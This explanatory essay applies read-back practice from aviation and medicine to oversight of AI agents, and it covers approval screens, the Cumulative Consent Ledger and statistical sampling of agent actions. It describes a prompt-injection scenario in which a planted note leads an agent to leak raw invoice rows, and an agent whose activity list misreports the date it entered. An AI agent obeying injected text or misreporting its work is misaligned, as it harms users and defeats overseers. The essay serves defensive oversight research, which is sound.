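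A fixed vocabulary makes a read-back easier to compare with the instruction because each item has a label and an expected form. Without clear labels, a read-back can contain the right numbers in the wrong places. An approach controller assigned a heading of 310 and a speed of 210, and missed the error when the pilot swapped them. Different wording can also make a correct read-back look wrong. In *SCOPE* (2026), which presents an automatic monitor of air traffic read-backs, one of two automated checkers rejected a correct read-back that used different words from the instruction. The tapes offer little evidence that standard wording prevents errors. Pilots used non-standard phrases in three of the 27 en-route errors, but there was no sign that the phrases caused them, and the sample was too small to settle the question.

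The sender also has to know the right answer well enough to notice a wrong one. Approach controllers caught 11 of 14 altitude errors and 16 of 21 frequency errors, but only 13 of 29 heading errors and 5 of 10 speed errors. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers do better with altitudes and frequencies because they assign the same ones routinely. A heading may apply to one aircraft for a minute or two, so the controller has to remember it while listening to the reply. A laboratory technician who reads a result from a screen doesn't have to remember it, and neither would a controller who wrote each heading down. People who give open-ended instructions to an AI agent may not have a precise right answer in mind.

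Finally, there has to be time to correct the error before someone acts on it. An aircraft takes a while to climb or turn, so a controller who notices an error a few seconds late can usually still prevent the harm. There is less time when the receiver is about to leave the conversation. Three of the seven errors that tower controllers missed followed messages ending with an instruction to contact ground control, and a pilot who has already changed frequency cannot hear a correction. In hospitals, finding time for the read-back itself is a concern. In *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, a survey of 92 people at one hospital, surgical staff rated no barrier higher than the availability of time.

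Read-back is also a poor substitute for asking the controller to repeat a message. Pilots in the four aviation studies requested a repeat 284 times, about twice as often as they made a read-back error. Cardosi notes that some pilots instead read back what they think they heard and hope the controller will catch any mistake. On the tapes, controllers missed about a third of read-back errors.

### What read-back cannot catch

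A read-back compares the message received with the message sent, so a wrong instruction will pass if it is repeated accurately. The Pennsylvania advisory describes a patient who received two doses of the antibiotic Zosyn before the pharmacy pointed out that it is a derivative of penicillin. Staff then stopped the drug, presumably because of an allergy. Reading back "Zosyn" would have confirmed the order without revealing the problem. The sender may notice the mistake on hearing the order repeated, but the read-back adds no evidence that it was wrong.

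Controllers' own mistakes are common enough to matter. Lennertz and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of incidents in Kansas City airspace in which controllers and pilots lost contact. According to the reports, 22% of these losses happened because a controller never gave the new frequency, 14% because a controller gave the wrong one, and 13% because of pilot error. A read-back cannot help when the controller gives no instruction, but questions from the receiver can catch some other controller mistakes. In one case, an approach controller gave flight 51 a speed restriction meant for flight 1751 of the same airline. The pilot of flight 51 asked whether the message was for that aircraft, and the controller redirected it.

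A correct read-back also doesn't guarantee the correct action. One pilot repeated a new frequency accurately, dialled a different one and had to call back. A correct read-back can even come from the wrong aircraft. At one tower, flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway. The controller cleared the closer aircraft to land, and the other one accepted the clearance. The closer aircraft landed without incident. Cardosi thinks the similar call signs and the short distance between the aircraft contributed to the mistake on both sides.

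Expectation makes such errors harder to hear. A tower controller told a pilot to change to runway 16 left, pausing before and after the words "change runway", and the pilot still read back 16 right. Cardosi attributes this to people's tendency to hear what they expect. Controllers have the same tendency, because they have just given the instruction and expect to hear it repeated. People may also miss errors in call signs, the names by which aircraft identify themselves, when an exchange is familiar. The three studies from the 1990s recorded 189 cases in which the pilot and controller used different call signs for the same flight, and more than half went uncorrected. The mismatch was often harmless because the controller could recognise the aircraft from its position or the pilot's voice.

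Congestion weakens the read-back loop when it is most needed. Only one person can usefully speak on a radio channel at a time, and each read-back takes up airtime. In the Kansas City recordings, the channel was in use 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour. Simultaneous speech blocked or partly covered almost 2% of transmissions. The busiest periods coincided with heavy air traffic, bad weather and turbulence, when pilots also had the most requests. Lennertz and colleagues add that controllers on a nearly full channel may speak faster, which makes them harder to understand, and that pilots have less opportunity to read back instructions.

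Sending routine clearances as text reduces radio congestion and lets pilots reread a message instead of relying on memory. It also removes the spoken read-back and its errors, but a pilot can still misread the text, and a controller can still send the wrong clearance.

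## Read-back between people and AI agents

A pilot who repeats a heading correctly will usually fly it, but an AI agent can repeat an instruction correctly and still do something else, because it has to turn the instruction into a series of actions that the person never spelled out. For example, an agent may accurately restate a user's request for a refundable hotel room and then book a non-refundable one.

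People and agents can check each other through three loops, which differ in who repeats what.

| Who repeats what | Errors the loop can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent restates the person's instruction | Misheard words, a wrong reading of an ambiguous request | Anything that goes wrong once the agent starts work |
| The system shows the exact action and its effect | A wrong date, file, amount or recipient, or a breach of the person's limits | Faults that the display omits or the person overlooks |
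| The person restates the agent's output | Misreading, or approval without reading | Errors in the output that the person repeats accurately |

When an agent restates an instruction, the person who gave it has to check the restatement for errors, a step called hear-back. Air traffic controllers train for this task and still missed about a third of the wrong read-backs in taped exchanges, and most people who use AI agents have no such training.

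### Explicit and implicit confirmation in voice systems

Telephone voice systems have restated callers' instructions since at least the early 1990s, in two main ways. Explicit confirmation is a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you want to leave from Turin?" Implicit confirmation puts the same information into the next question, as in "What time do you want to leave Turin?", and the system usually treats the lack of an objection as agreement.

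In *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System*, Danieli and Gerbino compared the two in trials of an Italian railway timetable service in 1993. The software recognised only 52% of words correctly in the first trial and 60% in the second, so there were many errors to catch.

| Callers | Confirmation | Successful enquiries | Average turns | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
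| 20 people new to such services | Explicit | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s |
| 20 people new to such services | Implicit | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s |
| 15 laboratory staff | Explicit | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s |
| 15 laboratory staff | Implicit | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s |

Calls with explicit confirmation took longer but succeeded more often. Newcomers spent about 6 minutes 46 seconds per successful enquiry (average time divided by success rate) with explicit confirmation and 6 minutes 32 seconds with implicit confirmation, a difference of only about 14 seconds. Staff spent about 50% longer per successful enquiry with explicit confirmation. However, other differences between the two versions complicate the comparison. The explicit version also answered questions about fares and train services, which lengthened its calls, and the implicit version sent callers to a human operator after three failed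 requests to repeat themselves.

A wrong implicit confirmation is awkward to correct. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) describes a Dutch caller who asked to go from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system asked what day the caller wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum, so the caller had to reject the destination as well as answer the question. Across 120 dialogues, callers used an average of 7.1 words after a wrong implicit confirmation and 3.4 after a wrong explicit one. Callers said nothing after three of the 29 wrong implicit confirmations, and a system could easily take that silence for consent.

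Explicit questions did not always produce clear answers either. Only 56.6% of those containing wrong information drew a "no" or an equivalent word, and some callers gave the right information instead. Software that detects only "no" would miss many of these objections. This part of Krahmer and colleagues' analysis excluded cases in which callers accepted wrong information, so these figures do not measure how often people agree to an error.

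They recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit questions when there are signs of trouble. For an agent that can spend money or delete files, the choice should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. An implicit restatement is enough for a search that the user can repeat, but the agent should never treat silence as approval for a payment. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers of voice applications, warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of an interaction and suggests confirming related items together rather than one by one.

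### Corrections can fail too

After a person notices an error, the system still has to record the correction accurately. In one example from *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a speaker spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system wrote "Zoe". In another, a series of specific questions reduced the word error rate of a financial statement from 41.0% to 2.4%. A question can also introduce an error. In one case from *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a system asked a speaker to repeat a word it had transcribed correctly, and the word disappeared from the transcript after the speaker answered. The system should therefore also read back the corrected version.

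Many newer voice agents start preparing an action while the person is still talking, so a correction may arrive too late. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "commitment boundary" for the moment when a provisional interpretation enters the system's memory, its plan or a request it is ready to execute. This can happen well before the commit point. An agent that has put the wrong city into its travel plan has crossed the boundary, even if nobody has bought a ticket yet. If the speaker then says "sorry, I meant Porto", the correction has to reach every part of the plan that depends on the old city. The survey cites tests in which a model had settled on an outdated request before the speaker's correction arrived. Reading back the whole request after the speaker has finished and before the agent acts would give the speaker a chance to notice the mistake.

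### Showing the action itself

A correct restatement at the start does not show what the agent did later, and the agent's own account of its work is weak evidence of what it did. Zhou and colleagues found a case where an agent's activity list said July 4th but its screen showed July 9th. Anyone who read only the list would have thought the date was correct, and the study's participants often began looking for an error by skimming that list. An approval display should therefore use a record that the agent cannot write to, such as the harness's log of executed commands.

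*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model plans missions for a group of drones. If the operator asks for two drones to search a collapsed building for signs of life, the model presents both a short summary of its plan and the code that will control the drones, and gives its reasoning on request. Nothing runs until the operator confirms. If the operator rejects the plan, perhaps because the wind has changed, the objection becomes a constraint on the next plan.

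An operator can approve code with a mistake in it, so Ji and colleagues overstate when they claim that this arrangement completely removes the risk of the model introducing errors during execution. Few people could check flight code carefully during a rescue, so most would probably rely on the summary, which comes from the same model and could differ from the code just as the activity list differed from the screen. In simulations with ten operators, the system reduced task time by about 64% compared with traditional command interfaces, but that figure covers the whole system and does not isolate the effect of the confirmation step.

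Whatever the display contains, the system must tie the approval to the exact action it will execute and ask for approval again if that action changes. It should also check the result because, as Xu and colleagues point out, carrying out an action is not evidence that it had the intended effect. For example, a payment system may accept a request without an error message and still leave the invoice unpaid.

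### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A note from one supplier contains planted instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A user who checks every detail of the request will still approve it, breaking their own rule that the auditor should receive only summary totals.

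*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorisation failure. The forbidden result depends on how the agent made the file, which an ordinary approval prompt does not show. A full log would include that step, but the reviewer would have to find it and connect it with the email. The researchers designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes the connection for the reviewer.

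The ledger follows four principles. First, it restates the user's intent by quoting the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer need not rely on memory. Second, it ties the approval to the exact action, showing the tool, file and recipient as an independent recorder captured them, and requires a new check if any of these change. Third, it states the combined consequence of the action and the earlier steps. In the invoice case, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. Fourth, it links each claim to the recorded events so the reviewer can check it, and shows where evidence is missing. The screen leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action is a violation.

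To produce the statement of consequences, a monitor tracks where each file came from. It treats each new file an agent writes as descended from everything the agent read to make it, including the sources of those sources. This is deliberately cautious, since the agent may have copied only part of the material. Ancestry alone cannot determine whether the action in the invoice case is allowed, because a legitimate file of totals would descend from the same raw rows, so the monitor must also check how the agent derived the file. It then classes the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

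### How well reviewers used the ledger

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four interfaces to decide whether to approve each of 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. The first interface, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence.

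| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Correct answers about the action | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

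Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 between the log and the ledger.

It is uncertain whether the ledger's organisation caused that last drop. After adjusting for differences among participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore be much better than a log, or no better. With only 20 people per interface, a few unusually careful or careless participants could shift the result. There is slightly stronger evidence that reviewers decided faster with the ledger than with the log, by an estimated 5.4 seconds, but the interval for that estimate only just excludes zero.

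Participants also approved fewer legitimate requests as they saw more information. The detection rate rose from 45% with the plain prompt to 76% with the ledger, and the false alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. The increase in false alarms matters more when unsafe requests are rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests were unsafe, reviewers with the plain prompt would stop 45 of them and refuse 825 legitimate requests. With the ledger, they would stop 76 and refuse about 1,400. The median decision also took about twice as long with the ledger, so stopping the 31 additional unsafe requests would take roughly 47 more hours of reviewing.

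That would be worthwhile if each unsafe request could expose a company's accounts, but not if the worst outcome were a badly named folder. The calculation is only illustrative because it applies rates from an experiment in which half the requests were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

The ledger had no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. The researchers suggest that a single statement may compress a long chain too much and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. This is a serious limitation for long-running agents, which can take more steps than the 12-step maximum in the experiment.

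### What happens when the monitor is wrong

Participants always saw correct statements of consequences, but in real use the monitor has to work out the consequences and can fail. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and classed six as unknown. It raised false alerts on five of 120 legitimate actions.

These misses could cancel the ledger's benefit. If reviewers caught none of the violations the monitor missed, their overall detection rate would fall from 76% to about 68%, the same as with the log. That is the worst case, because reviewers could still catch some violations from the user's restriction and the recorded events, which the ledger also shows. But reviewers who trust the statement may not look further. The researchers recommend an experiment with deliberately wrong statements to see whether people notice.

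The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models as agents, blocking reduced the malicious runs that caused unsafe effects from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. These results depend on a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of it, the monitor's detection rate for cumulative violations dropped from 86.2% to 63.8%, and blocking every unknown case left only 76.7% of legitimate tasks completed. They propose sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. That seems a better use of a reviewer than asking them to check actions the monitor can already judge.

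### Asking the person to restate the output

Asking the person to describe in their own words what the agent is about to do would reveal some misunderstandings that a click to approve would miss, and would make it harder to approve without reading. It would also take longer, so it suits a few important decisions better than a steady flow of small ones.

Evidence from a related task suggests that many people asked to restate an agent's action before approving it would do so incompletely. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants who saw an agent's finished work as a workflow recalled an average of 94% of the major steps, while those who saw it as a chat recalled 57%. A poor restatement may therefore be due to a poor display as much as to a careless reader. The study measured memory of finished work, so it does not show that restating an action before approval prevents errors.

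A person can also know which steps an agent took without being able to judge whether they were right. One agent in the same study read a set of existing reviews but failed to use them to filter out old entries before updating a spreadsheet. A person could correctly report that the agent had read the reviews and updated the spreadsheet, and still not realise that it had skipped the filtering.

Someone or something must also compare the restatement with the output. If the agent does this itself, it may accept a restatement that repeats its own mistake. A safer method is to ask for details that ordinary software can check. Before a large transfer, for example, the system could hide the amount and recipient so that the user can't copy them from the screen without thinking. It could then ask the user to enter both from the original invoice and compare them with the pending payment. This tests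 the user's understanding and can also reveal an error in the payment, because the invoice is independent evidence.

### Periodic restatement during a stream

A read-back at the start is not enough for a stream that runs for hours, because the person may forget a limit they set in the morning or the agent may lose track of it. At regular checkpoints, the system could restate the goal, the limits, the changes since the last check, and the next irreversible step. This proposal is an inference from the ledger's principles and from experience with read-back elsewhere. The ledger experiment tested single approvals, so it does not show that periodic restatement works.

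For the invoice agent, a restatement might look like this:

- **Goal:** reconcile the June supplier invoices.
- **Limits:** send the auditor summary totals only.
- **Changes since the last check:** created report.csv by copying 212 raw invoice rows.
- **Next irreversible step:** email report.csv to the auditor.

The user can see at a glance that the last two lines contradict the limit, even though the agent created the file long before it proposed the email. Each line also needs a reliable source. The goal and limits should appear in the user's own words, because an agent that rewrites them at every checkpoint could gradually change their meaning. If the user has revised a limit, the restatement should show the current wording and the time of the change. The list of changes should come from the recorder and the next step from the harness, with links to the evidence. The section on automatic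 filters covers further problems with machine-written summaries of long logs.

The ledger's median decision time of 33.2 seconds allows a rough estimate of the cost.

| Time between restatements | Reviewing time per agent in eight hours | Share of the reviewer's day | Most agents one reviewer could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 53 minutes | 11% | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 27 minutes | 5.5% | 18 |
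| 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.8% | 36 |
| 60 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.9% | 108 |

The figures in the last column are for a reviewer who does nothing else and takes no breaks, so a sensible workload would be far smaller. They also exclude the time needed to return to an unfamiliar task, investigate a problem or explain a correction. However, a restatement that reveals no changes may take only a few seconds to read.

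Counting steps works better than counting minutes when an agent's pace varies. In the earlier example, where one step in a hundred was wrong and each step took 15 seconds to diagnose and redo, the best interval between 33.2-second checks is about 21 steps. A restatement is also due before any commit point, even if the last restatement was only three steps earlier.

These times are realistic only if the text is short. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, 33.2 seconds is enough to read about 130 words, with no time left to open any evidence. An agent that has made 60 changes since the last checkpoint cannot list them all in that many words. The system could group routine changes, such as 40 edits to the same document, and list separately anything that touches money, permissions or other people's data. If the list is still too long to read, the checkpoints are too far apart.

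## Sampling a stream too long to review in full

A person who reads a short restatement every ten minutes still leaves most of an agent's actions unexamined. Reviewing a sample of those actions can serve the two purposes that *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control* (Girshick, 1954) describes: getting information about the output and removing defects from it. Reviewing a small sample gives good information about the output but removes few of its defects.

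Suppose a group of agents takes 100,000 actions a week and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer who checks a random 2%, or 2,000 actions, and recognises every error will find about 20. That is enough to estimate the error rate at between roughly 0.6% and 1.5% with 95% confidence, but the reviewer will miss the other 980 or so errors.

The precision of the estimated error rate depends on how many units the reviewer checks and hardly at all on the size of the stream, so 2,000 checks would give almost as precise an estimate for 100 million actions a week as for a much smaller stream. The share of errors the reviewer can stop, however, depends on the fraction of the stream sampled. Stopping even 2% of the errors requires the system to draw the sample before the commit point and hold the selected actions until the reviewer has finished.

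*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of checks needed to estimate a failure rate to a given relative precision is inversely proportional to that rate. To estimate a rate to within half its value, a reviewer has to find about 15 errors. That takes about 1,500 checks if one unit in a hundred is wrong and 15,400 if one in a thousand is. At 30 seconds a check, the work grows from 13 hours to 128.

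### What a clean sample shows

A reviewer may also find no errors. If a share *p* of units is wrong, the chance that *n* independent checks all find no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* checks without an error, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

If reviewers find no errors in 300 checks, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. With 30,000 checks, it is 0.01%. A stream of a million actions a day could still include up to 10,000 wrong actions a day at the 1% bound, or up to 100 at the 0.01% bound. At 30 seconds per check, 300 checks take two and a half hours and 30,000 take 250 hours.

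The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *d* of errors, the bound rises to about 3/(*nd*). Reviewers with the consent ledger caught 76% of errors, so from 300 clean checks they could conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.3%.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) applied a stricter version of this calculation to real conversations. They drew uniform samples totalling about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and used AI graders to look for misbehaviour. For one release, they wanted to rule out any new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate. With about 700,000 samples, the simple bound would be 0.0004%. Their threshold was about seven times higher, at 0.00286%, because they assumed that an audit would reliably notice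 a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

Even samples of this size miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million would have only about a 10% chance of containing one.

### Dodge's plan for continuous production

Long before AI, factories faced a similar problem, and one answer was acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks part of a finished batch and accepts or rejects the whole. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) points out that this method determines whether to accept a batch but does not estimate its error rate. It would suit a folder of edits that an agent made overnight, but someone would have to divide a continuous stream into batches first.

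In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for goods that came off a production line one after another. Shankar and Mohapatra (1994), in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan*, give its rules, which translate easily to an agent's actions:

1. Review every unit until *i* in a row are clean.
2. Then review only a random fraction *f* of the units.
3. On finding an error, return at once to reviewing every unit, until *i* in a row are clean again.
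4. Fix every error found.

Here *f* is the sampling fraction, not the false alarm rate of the earlier formula. Let *p* be the error rate and *Q* = (1 − *p*)^*i* the chance that *i* units in a row are clean. A period of full review lasts (1 − *Q*)/(*pQ*) units on average. A period of sampling lasts 1/(*fp*), since the reviewer has to check 1/*p* units to find an error and looks at only a fraction *f*. Combining the two gives the long-run share of units reviewed:

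*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*Q*).

The remaining error rate is *p*(1 − *F*), because errors remain only in unreviewed units. The table gives the results for *i* = 100 and *f* = 0.1.

| Error rate before review | Average full-review period | Average sampling period | Share reviewed | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 units | 10,000 units | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 173 units | 1,000 units | 23% | 0.77% |
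| 2% | 327 units | 500 units | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 3,358 units | 200 units | 95% | 0.25% |

The error rate after review is highest, at 1.09%, when about 2.07% of incoming units are wrong. If more are wrong, the rate after review falls because the stream spends most of its time under full review. This ceiling is the plan's main attraction because a designer can set it by choosing *i* and *f*, without knowing the agent's error rate.

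The sampling rate explains the last column. When reviewing one unit in ten, the reviewer misses about nine errors for each one found. Each cycle of full review and sampling therefore lets about nine errors through, however long it lasts, and at a 1% error rate a cycle lasts 1,173 units. An agent's log allows a partial remedy that a factory didn't have once its goods had shipped. When the sample turns up an error, the reviewer can go back through the unreviewed actions since the last one found clean and repair any that are still reversible.

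### The surge in reviewing load

The plan requires the most checking when the error rate is highest. Suppose some agents produce 500 actions an hour and a reviewer can check 120. At a 1% error rate, the plan requires about 116 checks an hour on average, which one person could just manage. At 5%, it requires 475, or four people. Even at 1%, the load jumps between 50 and 500 checks an hour, so the agents would have to slow down during full review or a second reviewer would have to be on call.

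Quality engineers knew that periods of full inspection could run too long. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans*, a 1958 Bell Labs paper, addressed this problem, and the sampling standard of ASTM, an American standards body, includes measures for it. Girshick adds that the size of such a task usually makes inspectors inefficient and careless.

Careless review badly weakens Dodge's plan because a missed error stays in the output and also shortens the period of full review. With a 5% error rate, reviewers who catch only 80% of errors leave 1.5% of units wrong, six times as many as perfect reviewers do. False alarms cause unnecessary review. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound actions, as in the first section's table, an agent that makes no mistakes will still have 95% of its work reviewed. A second person should therefore confirm an error before full review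 resumes.

Girshick's own plan limits each stretch of full review. He designed it for the US Census Bureau, which used it to check the work of card-punch operators. The inspector checks one random unit from each block of *k* and stops at the *m*th error. If this took *n* checks and *n* is less than *N*, the inspector reviews the next *N* − *n* blocks in full before sampling again. If it took at least *N* checks, sampling restarts immediately.

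The Census plan used *m* = 16 and *N* = 400, with blocks of 50 for operators doing well and 20 for the rest. If the sixteenth error turned up on the 250th check, the inspector would review only the next 150 blocks of 20, or 3,000 cards. With the smaller blocks, the plan guaranteed only that no more than 3.8% of cards would be wrong on average. A designer of an AI system could choose a stricter limit, but it would require more reviewing.

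### An alarm for a worsening stream

Dodge's plan reacts to every error, although a stream with a steady 1% error rate will keep producing them. An organisation that accepts its usual error rate may only want to know when the rate rises. A cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses above the usual rate over several days until they are strong evidence that the rate has risen.

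Suppose reviewers check 200 random actions a day and usually find two errors. Management wants to know if the rate doubles to four. Each day the system adds the number of errors found to a running total and subtracts three, the midpoint between two and four. If the result is negative, the total resets to zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches six. In this example, the agents' error rate doubles after day 4.

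| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

No single day's error count looks alarming. With these settings, the alarm takes about six days on average to detect a doubling, and it sounds falsely about once every 14 months. A simpler rule that sounds the alarm on any day with seven or more errors would take nine days on average and sound falsely roughly every seven months.

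An alarm's settings depend on the stream's normal behaviour, which is hard to establish for AI output. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a cumulative-sum alarm on one model, GPT-4o mini, and applied it unchanged to two others. It detected 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. In some tests, quality began to fall from the first turn, leaving no healthy period to use as a baseline. A designer should set the alarm using human-reviewed samples from the particular model and task.

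An alarm also leaves the cause unknown. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), which applies cumulative-sum alarms to agents' runs, cites research on methods for tracing failures afterwards. Those methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in only 14.2%.

### Tests that allow constant watching

A supervisor who checks the results every day and acts as soon as they look bad will raise too many false alarms with ordinary statistics. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Testing the results ten times as they accumulate, each time at the usual 5% level, produces a false alarm about 19% of the time.

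Some statistical tests remain valid however often someone looks at the results. One kind works like a bet against the claim that the error rate is 1%. The bettor starts with £1, doubles the money each time a check finds an error, and loses about 1% of it each time a check finds none. If the error rate really is 1%, the bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the money has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. Reaching £20 at any point is therefore good evidence that the error rate is above 1%. If the true rate is 2%, this typically takes about 800 checks, or about four days at 200 a day.

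A confidence sequence applies the same idea to an estimate. It gives a new interval after every check, and with 95% probability every interval in the series contains the true rate. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones because they must stay valid no matter when checking stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines a confidence sequence with predictions from earlier models to choose which test questions to ask a new model, so the intervals shrink faster.

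A single bet is poor at detecting a later change because it loses money while the error rate is low. After 1,000 checks at a 1% error rate, the £1 is typically worth about 4p. Starting a new £1 bet at every check and adding up all the winnings solves this. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches £80,000, false alarms will be at least 80,000 checks apart on average, or 400 days at 200 checks a day.

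*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to text and images, where nobody may know in advance what to count. The software uses past items to estimate how the stream may have changed, then bets that the next item will show the same change. It estimates what a healthy stream would look like from a stored set of earlier items. The guarantee against false alarms is exact only as that set becomes very large, but 30 items were enough in the paper's tests.

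One test used clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at a hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, together with the doctors' edits. The notes came from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the update substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. The notes had become more concise, and doctors less often had to restructure them or remove irrelevant content. Rheumatologists mostly considered this an improvement, so a person still had to judge whether a detected change had made the notes worse.

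Human labels are scarce in all these tests. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of them with many labels from another AI model. In a simulation in which the questions became harder partway through, the combination significantly shortened the average time to an alarm. The benefit was greater when the labelling model was more accurate.

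### Sampling more where harm is likely

With a random sample, reviewers spend most of their effort on harmless actions. Risk-weighted sampling makes dangerous actions more likely to be selected, but reviewers then have to correct for the unequal chances of selection when estimating the overall error rate.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 500 involve money or permissions and 9,500 are routine. The reviewer checks half of the risky actions and 2% of the routine ones, or 440 in all, and finds ten errors among the risky actions and two among the routine ones. Dividing 12 by 440 gives an error rate of 2.7%, which is far too high because risky actions are overrepresented in the sample. To correct for this, the reviewer divides each error by the chance of selecting that action. Each risky error then counts as two (1/0.5) and each routine error as 50 (1/0.02), so the estimated total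 is 20 + 100 = 120 errors, or 1.2% of all actions.

The reviewer caught about half of the errors that could do serious damage. A uniform sample of 440 would have caught about one of those 20. However, the estimate of total errors is less precise, because one more routine error in the sample would raise it by 50. The method therefore suits an organisation that cares more about catching serious errors than about knowing the exact error rate.

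Every unit needs some chance of being selected. If the reviewer never looks at routine actions, no correction to the results can reveal the errors among them, and the person who decided which actions were routine may have been wrong. The section on automatic filters covers software that decides which actions are routine.

Researchers use a related correction to measure failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful answers more often, and reweighting the results to estimate how often the original would produce them. An organisation can use this estimate to judge how often to expect a failure, but the method doesn't catch failures in the live stream because it only samples answers from a test.

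### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The share of units that reviewers flag, here called the observed rate, is not the true error rate. The detection rate and the false alarm rate link the two:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate.

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

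The reviewer in the first section's table flagged 5.75% of actions, with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The correction gives 0.75/75, or 1%, which is the true rate in that example. Several recent papers, including *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), apply the same formula to AI models that judge other models' output.

When errors are rare, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate were 4%, the same 5.75% would imply a true rate of 2.3%. If it were 6%, the formula would give a negative number. Few organisations know their false alarm rate that accurately. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments made the same point. Its automatic classifier had a measured false alarm rate of 3.2%, but that came from three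 mistakes in 94 cases, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The researchers allowed for this by recalculating their result 10,000 times with different plausible error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for an interval that accounts for the same uncertainty.

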